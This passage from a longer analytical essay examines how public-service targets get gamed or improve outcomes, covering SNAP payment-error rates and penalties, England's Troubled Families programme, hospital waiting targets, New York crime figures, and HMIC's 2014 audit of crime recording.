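It is less clear how much the insurer's money contributed to the faking. The taskforce found no evidence that any officer gained personally, or that senior commanders knew about it. It blamed numerical targets that officers considered meaningless and unachievable, along with poor supervision and devices that were easy to fool. The devices could record the location of each test, but the police had not switched this function on. The payments may help explain why the force wanted high numbers, but patrol officers seem to have faked tests mainly to satisfy their supervisors.

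The director of public prosecutions advised that faking a test was not a criminal offence. The taskforce recommended daily audits, a review of the funding agreement and a rethink of the 99.5 per cent target. IBAC, the state's anti-corruption commission, oversaw the police's response to its 23 recommendations.

### When American trainees left the programme

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, local agencies in the United States trained poor and unemployed people, and could earn awards if enough trainees found work. The awards went to the agencies, not to individual staff. Courty and Marschke describe how the government measured and rewarded these agencies in *The JTPA Incentive System*.

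An agency reported whether each trainee had a job on the day it formally closed their case, which it could do at any time up to 90 days after the training ended. Suppose 100 people finish a course and 60 of them have jobs. Over the next 90 days, 12 of the 60 lose their jobs and 15 of the other 40 find one. The agency's employment rate would be 60 per cent if it had to report everyone on the last day of training, and 63 per cent if it had to report everyone on day 90. But an agency that can choose the date for each person will report the 60 immediately and the 15 as soon as they start work, which truthfully gives it a rate of 75 per cent without helping any more people into work.

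Strategic reporting could be harmless if it only distorted the accounts, for example by making the employment rate misleading. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke tested whether it also diverted resources, such as staff time, from productive work. They concluded that it harmed the organisation's true goal.

The pair also proposed a way to detect gaming that nobody can observe directly. *A General Test of Gaming* compares the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after the measure starts to count towards awards. They infer gaming if the correlation falls, as it did in their data from a public organisation. The test is very close to Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect. However, the correlation can also fall without gaming if weak agencies improve until nearly all agencies have similar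 results, because there is then less real variation to measure.

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) case mixes regressional and adversarial Goodhart, because a trainee's employment varies from week to week, partly by luck, and managers picked the week when the result looked best. Federal officials learned of the gaming and revised the measures, but the new ones could be gamed in other ways. The programme's successor used an expanded version of the system, and *Performance Standards and Improving Government Performance* cites a 2002 GAO report that found gaming was still affecting who got services.

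### England's Troubled Families programme

In 2012 the British government allocated £448 million to help 120,000 families in England with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. It paid councils up to £4,000 per family, part of it for taking the family on and the rest if the family made sustained progress against set criteria or an adult moved into continuous work. By 2015 councils had claimed success for more than 116,000 families, and the government said councils had "turned around" 99 per cent of the families they worked with.

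The official evaluation, *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Bewley, George and colleagues, October 2016), used national administrative records and councils' data on who had taken part. It found no systematic evidence that the programme had affected employment, benefit claims or the other outcomes measured.

Both results can be true because of how the payments worked. Councils chose families who met the criteria at a particular time, often a bad one, and many of them would have improved without the programme. According to CYP Now's *Troubled Families programme 'has little impact'*, the evaluation found that a council could eventually receive full payment even if the programme had no overall effect.

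A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a council picks 1,000 families in which a child is truanting, and its help makes no difference. In any school term, a family in trouble has a 30 per cent chance of improving enough to qualify for payment, and a family that has improved has a 30 per cent chance of slipping back. After nine terms, 96 per cent will have qualified at least once, but only about half will be doing well at that point.

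This is mainly regressional Goodhart, the same mistake that exaggerated the effect of Britain's speed cameras. Councils had a financial reason to look for families about to improve, and doing so would have added an adversarial element. But the ordinary ups and downs of family life could have produced most of the success rate without such selection or any dishonesty.

Ministers defended the programme, and Lord Bourne, the communities minister, repeated that more than 116,000 families had seen significant improvements. That figure may be accurate, but it doesn't show how many of those families would have improved without the programme. The evaluators also had difficulties. *The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme*, from NIESR, the research institute that did the impact study, says it was unclear how well the families who took part represented the intended group.

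The government kept payment by results and committed another £900 million to reach 400,000 more families by 2020, but it also paid for a stronger evaluation. The *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020* found that 1.7 per cent of children in the programme were in care 19 to 24 months after joining, compared with 2.5 per cent in a comparison group. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the programme kept about eight in every thousand children out of care. That would be a valuable result, but a success rate of 99 per cent could not have shown whether the programme had achieved it.

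### How reviewers calculate the SNAP error rate

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once called food stamps, helps low-income Americans buy food. The federal government has historically paid for all the benefits, while the states decide who qualifies and how much each household gets. Since the states were spending federal money, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) measures how often they get these decisions wrong:

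$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{overpayments} + \text{underpayments}}{\text{total benefits}}$$

Underpayments add to the rate instead of cancelling out overpayments. Small mistakes do not count, and the threshold in fiscal year 2026 was $58.

Each state first reviews a random sample of households that receive SNAP, examining their income, expenses and other circumstances in detail. Federal reviewers then recheck about a third of the sample. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) reports that reviewers covered 45,467 cases in 2023, out of a caseload of 22.2 million households. The federal review ranged from 155 cases in Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin.

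Statisticians use the recheck to correct the state's figure. In simplified form,

$$\text{official rate} = f + b\,(S - s)$$

where $S$ is the error rate the state found in its full sample, $s$ is the rate it found in the cases that federal reviewers rechecked, and $f$ is the rate federal reviewers found in those same cases. The coefficient $b$ reflects how closely the two sets of findings move together. Suppose a state finds errors of 5 per cent in its full sample and 4.5 per cent in the rechecked cases, where federal reviewers find 6 per cent. If $b$ is 1, the official rate is 6 + (5 − 4.5), or 6.5 per cent.

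The correction works only for mistakes that federal reviewers can detect. If a state reviewer revises a file to hide an overpayment and the federal reviewer accepts it, $f$ equals $s$ and the state's figure stands.

### Consultants who made errors disappear

Between 2004 and 2015 the federal government awarded states more than $220 million in bonuses for low or improving error rates and assessed almost $27 million in penalties for high ones. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, reported that all eight states it visited had used private consultants or review committees to reduce the errors their own reviewers had found.

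One method was to ask for more payslips than usual and average a household's income over a longer period, which in one case cut an error from $91 to $74. In another case, a reviewer who had found an overpayment helped the recipient identify prescription costs that nobody had reported when the state set the benefit. These costs may well have been genuine, but looking for them only in cases with an error biased the results, and federal policy prohibited it.

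The auditors compared error rates in the year before and the year after seven of the states hired a consultant.

| State | Year hired | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 2004 | 8.77% | 4.94% |
| Nebraska | 2005 | 5.60% | 4.45% |
| Florida | 2007 | 8.59% | 4.15% |
| Wisconsin | 2009 | 7.38% | 1.11% |
| Texas | 2010 | 6.90% | 2.13% |
| Maryland | 2012 | 6.06% | 3.40% |
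| Vermont | 2014 | 9.66% | 2.58% (provisional) |

The states' rates fell by an average of 55 per cent, or 52 per cent after allowing for the national trend. The federal agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. States may also be more likely to hire a consultant after an unlucky year, in which case their rates would have fallen somewhat anyway. Sampling error could explain Nebraska's drop of about one percentage point, but hardly Wisconsin's drop of more than six. The auditors found no sign that better training or computer systems were responsible, but they probably went too far in attributing the whole fall to the consultants.

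The states' own records are more convincing. In one state, the reviewers' extra efforts lowered the reported error rate from 3.86 to 3.45 per cent. A committee in what appears to be the same state then lowered it from 3.45 to 2.91 per cent. Together these steps removed about a quarter of the reported errors without correcting any household's benefit. One state's SNAP director told the auditors that bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

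The audit led to a series of legal settlements. In 2017 Virginia paid $7.15 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. The state admitted that its consultant had trained reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct, and to look for a reason to drop the case from the sample if they could not. Reviewers protested that this was dishonest. Their manager pressured and intimidated them, and some said the manager had threatened to fire them.

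Wisconsin paid nearly $7 million and Texas more than $15 million. Florida paid $17.5 million in 2021 and gave up $14.7 million in unpaid bonuses, without any finding of liability. The Department of Justice's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million* reports that the government had by then recovered over $60 million from seven state agencies and the consultant.

This was adversarial Goodhart, and it made the metric unusable for a time. USDA had celebrated a national error rate of 3.2 per cent for the 2013 fiscal year, the lowest in the programme's history. It then reviewed every state's system and found data problems in 42 of 53 agencies, so it could not calculate a national rate for 2015, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. Biased reviews contributed to the record low, but so did a 2012 change that raised the size of the errors the department ignored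 from $25 to $50.

Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018, but the states still do the first review. In 1987, a National Academies panel warned that this arrangement gave state reviewers a conflict of interest, and recommended that only federal staff review cases. The 2015 audit repeated the warning and suggested using federal or independent reviewers.

### The price of crossing 6 per cent

Under a law passed in July 2025, a state's error rate will determine how much of its SNAP benefits it must pay for from October 2027, the start of the 2028 fiscal year.

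| Error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For the first year, a state can use the lower of its 2025 and 2026 rates. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies. States with a rate of at least 13.33 per cent in 2025 get a one-year delay, and those that reach that rate in 2026 get a two-year delay.

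The national error rate for 2025 was 10.62 per cent. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), written for a think tank that wants to repeal the rule, estimates that 35 states would have to pay based on their 2025 rates. The total cost to states in the first year would be about $9 billion.

Nebraska's rate was 5.90 per cent. If its 2026 rate is just above 6 per cent, Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that it will owe about $20 million for 2029. Since that is 5 per cent of benefits, the state must issue about $400 million a year, and a tenth of a percentage point is $400,000. An extra $400,000 in mistakes could therefore cost Nebraska $20 million, or $50 for each dollar. In general, if $r$ is a state's error rate as a fraction and is below 0.06,

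$$\text{cost per dollar of extra error} = \frac{0.05}{0.06 - r}$$

for a state that makes just enough extra mistakes to cross the line. Wisconsin, at 5.72 per cent, would pay about $18 for each dollar.

Near the top of the scale, a higher error rate can spare a state from paying for at least a year. With a rate of 13.18 per cent, New York would pay about $1.15 billion in 2028. If it had made roughly $12 million more in errors, its rate would have reached 13.33 per cent and it would have paid nothing that year. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 per cent, the largest improvement of any state, and may owe about $100 million as a result. If its rate had not changed, it would have avoided that payment for at least a year. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called a similar case in Hawaii a perverse incentive, so critics on both sides of the wider argument about SNAP agree on this point.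 An official would be reckless to make errors on purpose, but a state just above 13.33 per cent has little financial reason to lower its rate quickly.

### Chance, and families the rate leaves out

Crossing a threshold often depends on luck. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that the average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 points wide, while the middle tiers are only two points wide. Illinois had a rate of 9.91 per cent in 2023. If that were its true rate, new samples would have put it in the 10 per cent tier about 51 per cent of the time and in the 15 per cent tier about 46 per cent.

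This is regressional Goodhart, and sampling errors can cost states large sums. A state with a true rate of 5.5 per cent and a typical standard error would have to pay about one year in three, and a state with a true rate of 6.5 per cent would avoid paying just as often. The older penalties, which remain in force, allow for sampling error by using the lower end of the confidence interval and requiring two bad years in a row.

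Bauer and Schanzenbach's further argument, that so much randomness undermines the incentive to run the programme better, seems too strong. By the same calculation, a state that cut its true error rate from 6.5 to 5.5 per cent would lower its expected bill by about 2.1 per cent of benefits. A state that issued $1 billion a year would save $21 million on average by avoiding $10 million in mistakes. That is a powerful incentive, even though the saving is uncertain in any one year. The rates are not entirely random either, since five states have stayed below 6 per cent every year since 2022.

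States seem to be responding. A survey described in OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) found that most state agencies were analysing the causes of their errors and that many planned to hire more staff to reduce them. States can also lower the rate by turning people away, because wrongly refusing benefits to an eligible family does not count as a payment error. USDA measures wrongful refusals separately and attaches no comparable penalty to them.

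Suppose 80 of every 100 households on SNAP have steady incomes and an error rate of 3 per cent, while the other 20 have irregular earnings and an error rate of 20 per cent. If all receive the same benefit, the state's overall error rate is 6.4 per cent. The state then demands so much paperwork that half of the households with irregular earnings give up. Its error rate falls to 4.9 per cent and it owes nothing, even though it calculates the remaining households' benefits no more accurately than before. This would be adversarial Goodhart even though the records are truthful, as when a job-training agency avoids people who are hard to place.

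It is not yet clear how often this has happened. Corinth's *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (2026) finds that the national caseload fell by 9.9 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, and examines the concern that states caused much of the fall by cutting off eligible households. The same law also tightened the eligibility rules, which would have reduced the caseload anyway. However, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) notes that the losses far exceed official forecasts and include many children and older people whom the new rules did not target. It is therefore fairly likely that some states have made SNAP harder to get, though forecasts can also be wrong. A better test would be whether caseloads fell most in states close to a threshold, after allowing for how many residents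 the new eligibility rules affected.

Congress was still debating the cost-sharing rule at the end of 2026. A Senate bill would delay the rule by a year, to October 2028, while the House version would leave it unchanged (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill*, 2026). In December, Boccia and Turman urged Congress to reject any delay, arguing that a delay would let states with high error rates keep charging federal taxpayers for their mistakes (*States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, 2026).

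The Senate bill would also raise the share of benefits paid by states with error rates of 10 per cent or more, from 15 to 20 per cent, starting in the 2031 fiscal year. States just below that rate would still pay 10 per cent. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that California issues nearly $13 billion in benefits a year, so a rise in its error rate from 9.99 to 10 per cent would cost the state about $1.3 billion, twice as much as under current law.

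## Evidence that targets can improve services

Comparing places that had a target with similar places that did not is a better test of how often targets fail than collecting scandals, because scandals attract auditors and journalists. Several of the best comparisons come from England in the early 2000s, when the government relied heavily on targets. Their results are much more favourable to targets than the history of faked breath tests would suggest.

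### Extra money to cut robbery

Robbery rose fast in England around 2000, partly because teenagers had begun to carry mobile phones, which other teenagers stole. In March 2002 the government announced the Street Crime Initiative, which gave ten of the 43 police forces in England and Wales a total of about £24 million a year. This added only about 1 per cent to their usual funding, but the forces also came under intense pressure to reduce robbery. Recorded robbery had to fall to 14 per cent below its 1999–2000 level by 2004–05, and the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, chaired the meetings that reviewed the figures.

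In *Crime and Police Resources*, Machin and Marie (2005) compared the ten forces chosen for the scheme with the rest. In the ten forces, robberies fell from 4.39 per 1,000 people in the year before the scheme to 3.31 two years later, while elsewhere they rose from 0.70 to 0.83. After allowing for local economic conditions, they estimated that the scheme had cut robbery by 29 per cent.

But ministers had picked forces with a lot of robberies, just after a year in which robbery had jumped in those areas, so some of the fall was probably regression to the mean. The estimate dropped to 17 per cent when Machin and Marie left that year out of the baseline, and to 15 per cent when they also left out areas with no close match in the other group. They then checked 22 years of figures and found that the ten forces' largest one-year improvement relative to the rest came in 2002–03.

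Machin and Marie found no rise in burglary or vehicle crime, which police might have neglected while concentrating on robbery. Robbery in the ten forces fell by 21 per cent compared with districts just across the boundary, and by 16 per cent compared with districts further away. The larger figure could mean that some robbers moved across the boundary, but the difference between the two figures was well within the margin of error.

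On the two cautious estimates, the scheme prevented 10,800 to 12,800 robberies a year. The Home Office put the social cost of a robbery at £12,094, which makes the benefit £131 million to £154 million a year. In *Street crime*, the criminologist Marian FitzGerald puts the government's direct spending on the whole initiative at £67 million, much more than the police grants alone. Even if the government spent all of that in one year, the benefit would be about twice the cost.

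The main weakness is that Machin and Marie had to measure robbery with police records, because the national victimisation survey left out children under 16 and was too small to use locally. They also did not test whether thefts from the person had gone up. *Street crime in London* (Curran, Dale and colleagues, 2005) gives figures for the capital, where street crime peaked at the end of October 2001.

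| London | Year to October 2001 | Year to October 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery of personal property | 44,855 | 43,180 | −4% |
| Snatch theft | 17,389 | 20,637 | +19% |
| Pickpocketing | 24,294 | 32,310 | +33% |
| Total | 86,538 | 96,127 | +11% |

A robbery is a theft with force or the threat of it, so if a boy pulls a phone out of someone's hand, an officer can often defend recording it as either a robbery or a snatch theft. London recorded 11,264 extra snatch thefts and pickpocketings, about as many as all the robberies that the scheme supposedly prevented in ten forces. They can't all be robberies recorded as theft, since pickpocketing had started to rise in late summer 2001, months before the scheme began. But police inspectors and court officials told Curran and colleagues that officers had become more sensitive about how they recorded street crime, and it seems unlikely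 that many robbers had switched to pickpocketing.

London's street crime had also been falling for three months before the extra policing began, and it then fell almost as fast in boroughs outside the initiative as in those inside it, perhaps because phones had become less exciting to steal. The initiative probably did reduce robbery, though 15 per cent looks like a high estimate, and the effect of the target can't be separated from the effect of the money. FitzGerald reports that robbery was rising again by 2007, and that an official inspection had found some of the progress reports sent to ministers little more than "aspirational".

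### Hospital waiting times in England and Scotland

In 2000 the government told English hospitals that no patient should wait more than 18 months for non-emergency treatment, and it lowered the limit in steps to six months by December 2005. It published each hospital's results and could fire managers whose hospitals missed the target. Scotland's health service had followed the same policies as England's until 1999, but Scotland chose not to adopt this system. It kept a 12-month guarantee, published no figures for individual hospitals and put little pressure on managers.

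Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the targets. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days. Long waits, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits grew by about a day. English hospitals also treated 11 per cent more non-emergency patients. A companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care* (2008), found that long waits became less common in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the improvement differed.

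Propper and colleagues then looked for the damage that critics had predicted. Hospitals did not treat fewer emergency patients or send people home sooner. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by a third of a percentage point relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7 per cent. That fall is too large to credit confidently to the targets, but it suggests that hospitals were not neglecting their sickest patients on any scale. Waiting times also did not cluster just under the limit, perhaps because the limit kept falling. A hospital that left people waiting 14 months under a 15-month limit would have had patients over the limit when it fell to 12.

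Hospitals manipulated their waiting lists to some extent, or appeared to. Managers could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable, which stopped their waiting time from counting, or remove patients from the list. Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals by the share of their patients who were about to exceed the limit. When that share rose by one percentage point, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the next quarter, but it also removed 14 more and suspended 8 more. Some of the patients removed had died, recovered or gone elsewhere. The death rates show no harm, but they cover only patients whom the hospital treated, which excludes anyone who lost a place on the list and never had the operation.

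Later research found another way the figures could mislead. According to Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), Marques and colleagues studied English hospital records for 2006 to 2009 and found that official waits fell drastically while the total time patients waited did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer on preliminary work before they joined the list. These findings do not refute Propper and colleagues, who studied a mostly earlier period. But Propper and colleagues also measured waits from the day a doctor decided to admit the patient, so they would have missed any delay that hospitals moved to before that decision.

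### The four-hour emergency target

From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival, a figure the government later lowered to 95. Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* examined all 155 hospital trusts and found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects that people had suggested.

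In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) found that the four-hour target had a side effect and a much larger benefit. The target covered every hospital at once, which left no comparison group, so they used the pattern of waiting times. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one minute to the next, but the real figures had a very large spike at four hours. Gruber and colleagues estimated the smooth curve expected without the target and measured how far the real one departed from it.

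Gruber and colleagues estimate that the four-hour target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from above four hours to below. Doctors met the target partly by admitting people who would otherwise have gone home. The researchers call these admissions placeholders because the patients received hardly any treatment on the ward. The admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients.

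This result holds only if the patients whom doctors hurried through were no healthier than the rest. Gruber and colleagues found little difference in the characteristics they could observe. They also tested whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions had saved the lives. Deaths fell more at the levels of severity where the target shortened waits more. When wards were less crowded, the target produced more extra admissions but saved no more lives. Shorter waits are therefore the more likely cause, which is consistent with a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England. Medical Xpress' *5 hour+ emergency care wait before admission linked to heightened death risk* (2022) reports that the study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours.

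The reduction in deaths shrinks over time but remains large. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that the target cut affected patients' chance of dying within a year from 9 per cent to 8.7 per cent and prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13. The cost per year of life gained was about what the health service normally pays for an extra year of healthy life.

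The four-hour target for hospital waits seems to have saved thousands of lives, even though hospitals can game it by admitting patients at three hours and 58 minutes for no medical reason. One reason may be that waiting is itself harmful, so a hospital that really shortens waits has already done part of what the funder wants. A police force that makes more arrests may not have achieved any of what its funder wants.

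### Averages across many studies

*The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016), a meta-analysis, found a small positive effect on average, and one two to three times as large where agencies followed what Gerrish counts as best practice. George and van der Wal, in *Does Performance-Related-Pay work*, pooled 48 estimates from 13 studies of public employees and also found a small positive effect, which varied by country and by the outcome measured. A review by the Wales Centre for Public Policy, *Performance Management and Public Service Improvement*, concludes that performance management can make services more effective but finds less hard evidence that it saves money.

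These averages are good evidence against the view that targets always backfire. They are much less useful to a funder deciding whether to base police funding on recorded burglary, because a small positive average can include large gains in some services and harm in others. The averages will also be too high if the studies measured success with figures that managers had manipulated.

### Signs of a real gain

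A funder can look for several signs that an improvement is real.

| What to check | A real gain | A gain only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Records the agency does not control, such as deaths, insurance claims, hospital admissions and surveys | Improve as well | Stay the same |
| Cases close to a threshold | Change smoothly | Bunch on the side that counts as success |
| Neighbouring categories | Stay level or improve | Get worse by about as much as the target improves |
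| Offences that are hard to hide | Fall as well | Fall less than offences that are easy to relabel |

None of these signs is conclusive. Emergency waits bunched heavily at four hours even though the gain was real, so a spike shows that staff are responding to the threshold, but not whether patients benefit. London's pickpocketing figures show that relabelled crimes can be hard to tell from a separate increase. Outside records are usually the best check, but they exist for only a few crimes.

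### New York's police figures against outside records

New York is the best place to try these checks because its recorded crime fell so much under CompStat and so many retired officers said they knew of altered reports. In *The City that Became Safe*, Zimring (2011) compared police figures with other records for roughly 1990 to 2009.

| Crime | Fall in police figures | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
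| Homicide | 82% | Health departments' death records matched almost perfectly from year to year |
| Car theft | 94% | Insurance claims implied a fall of just over 90% |
| Robbery | 84% | Killings during robberies fell by more than 84% |

If robberies had only halved and officers had produced the rest of the recorded drop by hiding cases, killings during robberies, which are hard to hide, should have roughly halved too. However, these killings might have fallen further if robbers had stopped carrying guns, which New York's police were trying to make them do. Scientific American's *How New York City Beat Crime* reports that the count of these killings also comes from the police, though from a citywide office instead of the precincts, and that victim surveys confirmed the falls in robbery and burglary. Gotham Gazette (2004) likewise found that survey and police figures for the city both dropped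 markedly in the 1990s.

Police and insurance figures on car theft differ more than their percentage falls suggest. For every 100 thefts in 1990, the police figures imply six in 2009 and the insurance figures nearly ten. If both sources covered the same cars, police records would be missing more than a third of the remaining thefts. They probably do not cover the same cars, and owners need a police report to make a claim, so police are unlikely to have hidden thefts on a large scale. But the comparison confirms the long fall much better than it confirms the figure for any one year. Even a near-perfect correlation between the two sources would not reveal whether police hid the same share of thefts every year.

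William Bratton, who was police commissioner when CompStat began, argued in 2010 that if commanders had produced the fall in crime by downgrading offences, grand larceny should have fallen the most (quoted in The Society Pages' *true crime numbers*, 2010). Officers can easily downgrade grand larceny by undervaluing the stolen goods, yet it fell by only about 55 per cent between 1993 and 2009, while car thefts fell by 90 per cent and homicides by 76 per cent, from 1,951 to 471.

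This is good evidence that the decline was not entirely invented, but it does not rule out a lot of downgrading, because different crimes can fall at different rates for ordinary reasons. Suppose grand larceny really fell by 40 per cent, from 100 cases to 60, and officers then downgraded a quarter of the remaining cases. The records would show 45 cases, a fall of 55 per cent, which is still much smaller than the fall in car theft.

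Comparing the same crime across cities avoids that problem. Zimring compared New York with the median of the other large American cities, leaving out Manhattan because its population had changed. New York's declines in robbery, burglary and car theft exceeded the median by 21 to 32 percentage points, but its declines in larceny and assault exceeded it by only 2 and 4 points. If New York's officers had downgraded thefts far more than officers elsewhere, larceny should have had one of the largest declines relative to other cities. The comparison would not detect downgrading that was equally common in other cities, many of which had copied CompStat.

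Zimring thinks changes in policing caused much of New York's extra decline, and he rates CompStat as "probably effective". But the city also added thousands of officers and focused on the most dangerous streets in the same decade, and he can't separate CompStat's effect from the effects of those changes. The evidence that crime fell in New York is therefore strong, but the evidence that judging commanders by crime figures caused the fall is weaker.

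This evidence doesn't contradict the retired officers, because crime can fall while police also manipulate the records. Suppose a city's robberies fall from 10,000 to 6,000 a year, but officers begin to downgrade one in ten. The records will leave out 600 robberies and show 5,400, a fall of 46 per cent instead of the actual 40. The police homicide count will still match the death certificates, and a victim survey with a margin of error of ten points will appear to confirm the recorded fall in robberies. The city will be much safer, even though its robbery figures are wrong. Washington may have been in a similar position when homicides fell and officers were relabelling thefts.

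The checks are weakest for common, minor crimes. In 2025 New York's homicides fell by 21 per cent and its shootings by 20 per cent, but Vital City found more limited progress on everyday safety. Bratton would expect roughly this pattern from honest records. However, the R Street Institute's *Crime is falling, officials say* cites national data suggesting that 70 per cent of property crime victims never report the crime. When the police commissioner announced a 20 per cent fall in retail theft, Manhattan's chamber of commerce was still lobbying for tougher laws against it. Shops may have had fewer thefts, or called the police less often. Their stock losses would be a better guide than the police count or the lobbying.

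## How crime statistics are audited

Auditors can use death certificates and insurance claims to detect false figures for only a few kinds of crime. For others, such as an ordinary assault or a stolen phone, they have to review what the victim told the police and work out what officers should have recorded.

### From a sample to an error rate

An audit of this kind has five steps.

1. Auditors draw a random sample of calls and other reports from the public, including those that never led to a crime record.
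2. Trained reviewers who do not answer to the local commander listen to each call, read the log and decide which crimes the counting rules required the police to record.
3. They compare their list with the police records.
4. They estimate the share of crimes that police left out or put in the wrong category, with a margin of error.
5. They publish the result.

Suppose the reviewers find 400 crimes in their sample, and the police recorded only 340 of them. The other 60 are 15 per cent of the total, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

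$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. If the police recorded 10,000 crimes that year, the public had reported about 10,000/0.85, or 11,800. Allowing for the margin of error, the number could be anywhere from 11,300 to 12,300.

That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but a funder usually wants to know whether crime went up or down. Suppose recorded crime falls by 5 per cent to 9,500 the next year, and a second audit of 400 crimes finds 20 per cent unrecorded. The best estimate is that reported crime rose by 1 per cent, but the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points either way, so reported crime could still have fallen by the recorded 5 per cent. The auditors would need to check about 4,000 crimes in each year to reduce the margin to two points.

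The source of an audit sample matters as much as its size. An auditor who samples only crime records will miss robberies that police never recorded, and one who samples only records of serious crimes will also miss those that officers downgraded to minor ones. Suppose a city records 4,000 grand larcenies, all correctly, and 20,000 petty larcenies, 2 per cent of which should have been grand. An audit of the 4,000 would find no errors, even though the city has missed 400 grand larcenies, or 9 per cent of the true total.

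### The inspection of England and Wales in 2014

*Crime-recording* (2014), by HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, is the fullest published example of such an audit. HMIC first visited all 43 forces to learn how they received reports of crime. It then asked each force for a list of its incidents in the year to October 2013. It chose a period that ended before it announced the inspection so that forces could not change their habits in response.

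The auditors sampled incidents by the category a call handler first gave them, because sampling by the final category would have missed any burglary that an officer had wrongly closed as a "suspicious incident". They sampled extra robberies and sexual offences, which each made up only about 2 per cent of recorded crime, and corrected for the extra cases when they calculated the national rate. They listened to calls that lasted between two and 45 minutes. An expert outside the audit team reviewed the decisions, and forces could challenge them, but a senior HMIC official made the final decision after consulting the national crime registrar.

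The auditors found that forces should have recorded 6,880 crimes and had recorded 83 per cent of them, or 81 per cent after weighting, with a margin of error of two points. HMIC concluded that police were failing to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year.

| Type of crime | Share that police did not record |
|---|---|
| Violence | 33% |
| Sexual offences | 26% |
| Criminal damage | 14% |
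| Burglary | 11% |
| All crime except fraud | 19% |

Most of the reported crimes that went unrecorded were lost between the first call and the crime record. When staff at a central recording office took a report directly, they recorded 98 per cent of crimes. When a call handler logged an incident first, often leaving an officer at the scene to decide whether to record a crime, forces recorded 81 per cent. Part of that gap arose because call handlers sent the simpler and less serious cases to the recording office.

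HMIC found that 96 per cent of recorded crimes were classified correctly, so downgrading, the main complaint in New York and Washington, was a much smaller problem than failing to record crimes at all. Officers had also cancelled some records because they decided that no crime had taken place. HMIC checked 3,246 of these decisions, all in rape, violence or robbery cases, and judged 664 wrong, including 220 in rape cases. But forces cancelled only 3.1 per cent of recorded crimes, so if a fifth of all cancellations were wrong, the wrong ones removed about 0.6 per cent of recorded crime.

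The real rate of missing crimes was probably somewhat higher than 19 per cent. The sample covered reporting routes that produced 92 per cent of recorded crime, but reports made at a police station counter or to an officer in the street often leave nothing for an auditor to check. One inspector happened to be at a counter when a woman reported the theft of her phone, her handbag and £40. The clerk wrongly told her that the police would not record a crime unless she could supply the phone's serial number, and ignored the bag and the money. HMIC also checked separate computer systems that specialist units used, often for cases involving vulnerable people. Forces had recorded only 500 of the 912 crimes it found there.

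HMIC did not check whether forces had recorded crimes that never happened. The omission seems to matter little, because HMIC had earlier found none in almost 3,000 incidents from eight forces.

The audit measured errors much better than it explained them. Inspectors looked for hard evidence that officers had manipulated figures to meet targets and found little, though several forces accepted that pressure had distorted recording in the past. HMIC mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. Almost all the errors left crimes out, which would normally suggest pressure, but leaving a crime out also saves work, so a tired or badly trained officer would make the same kind of error as one who wanted better figures.

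### What a force-level audit would cost

HMIC did not have the resources for samples large enough to produce a reliable figure for each force. A margin of error of five percentage points requires a sample of about 290 crimes under its planning assumptions. Sampling that many for each of six types of crime in 43 forces would require roughly 74,000 crimes, more than ten times the national sample. At half an hour per crime, the review would take one auditor more than 20 years.

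The smaller samples were still large enough to show extreme differences between forces. Of the crimes that forces had logged as incidents, Greater Manchester had recorded 265 of 388 and West Midlands 328 of 332, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Cambridgeshire had recorded 41 of 58 and Cumbria 71 of 85, but sampling error could explain that difference. On this evidence, a funder could reasonably have sent more auditors to Greater Manchester but could not have reliably ranked all 43 forces.

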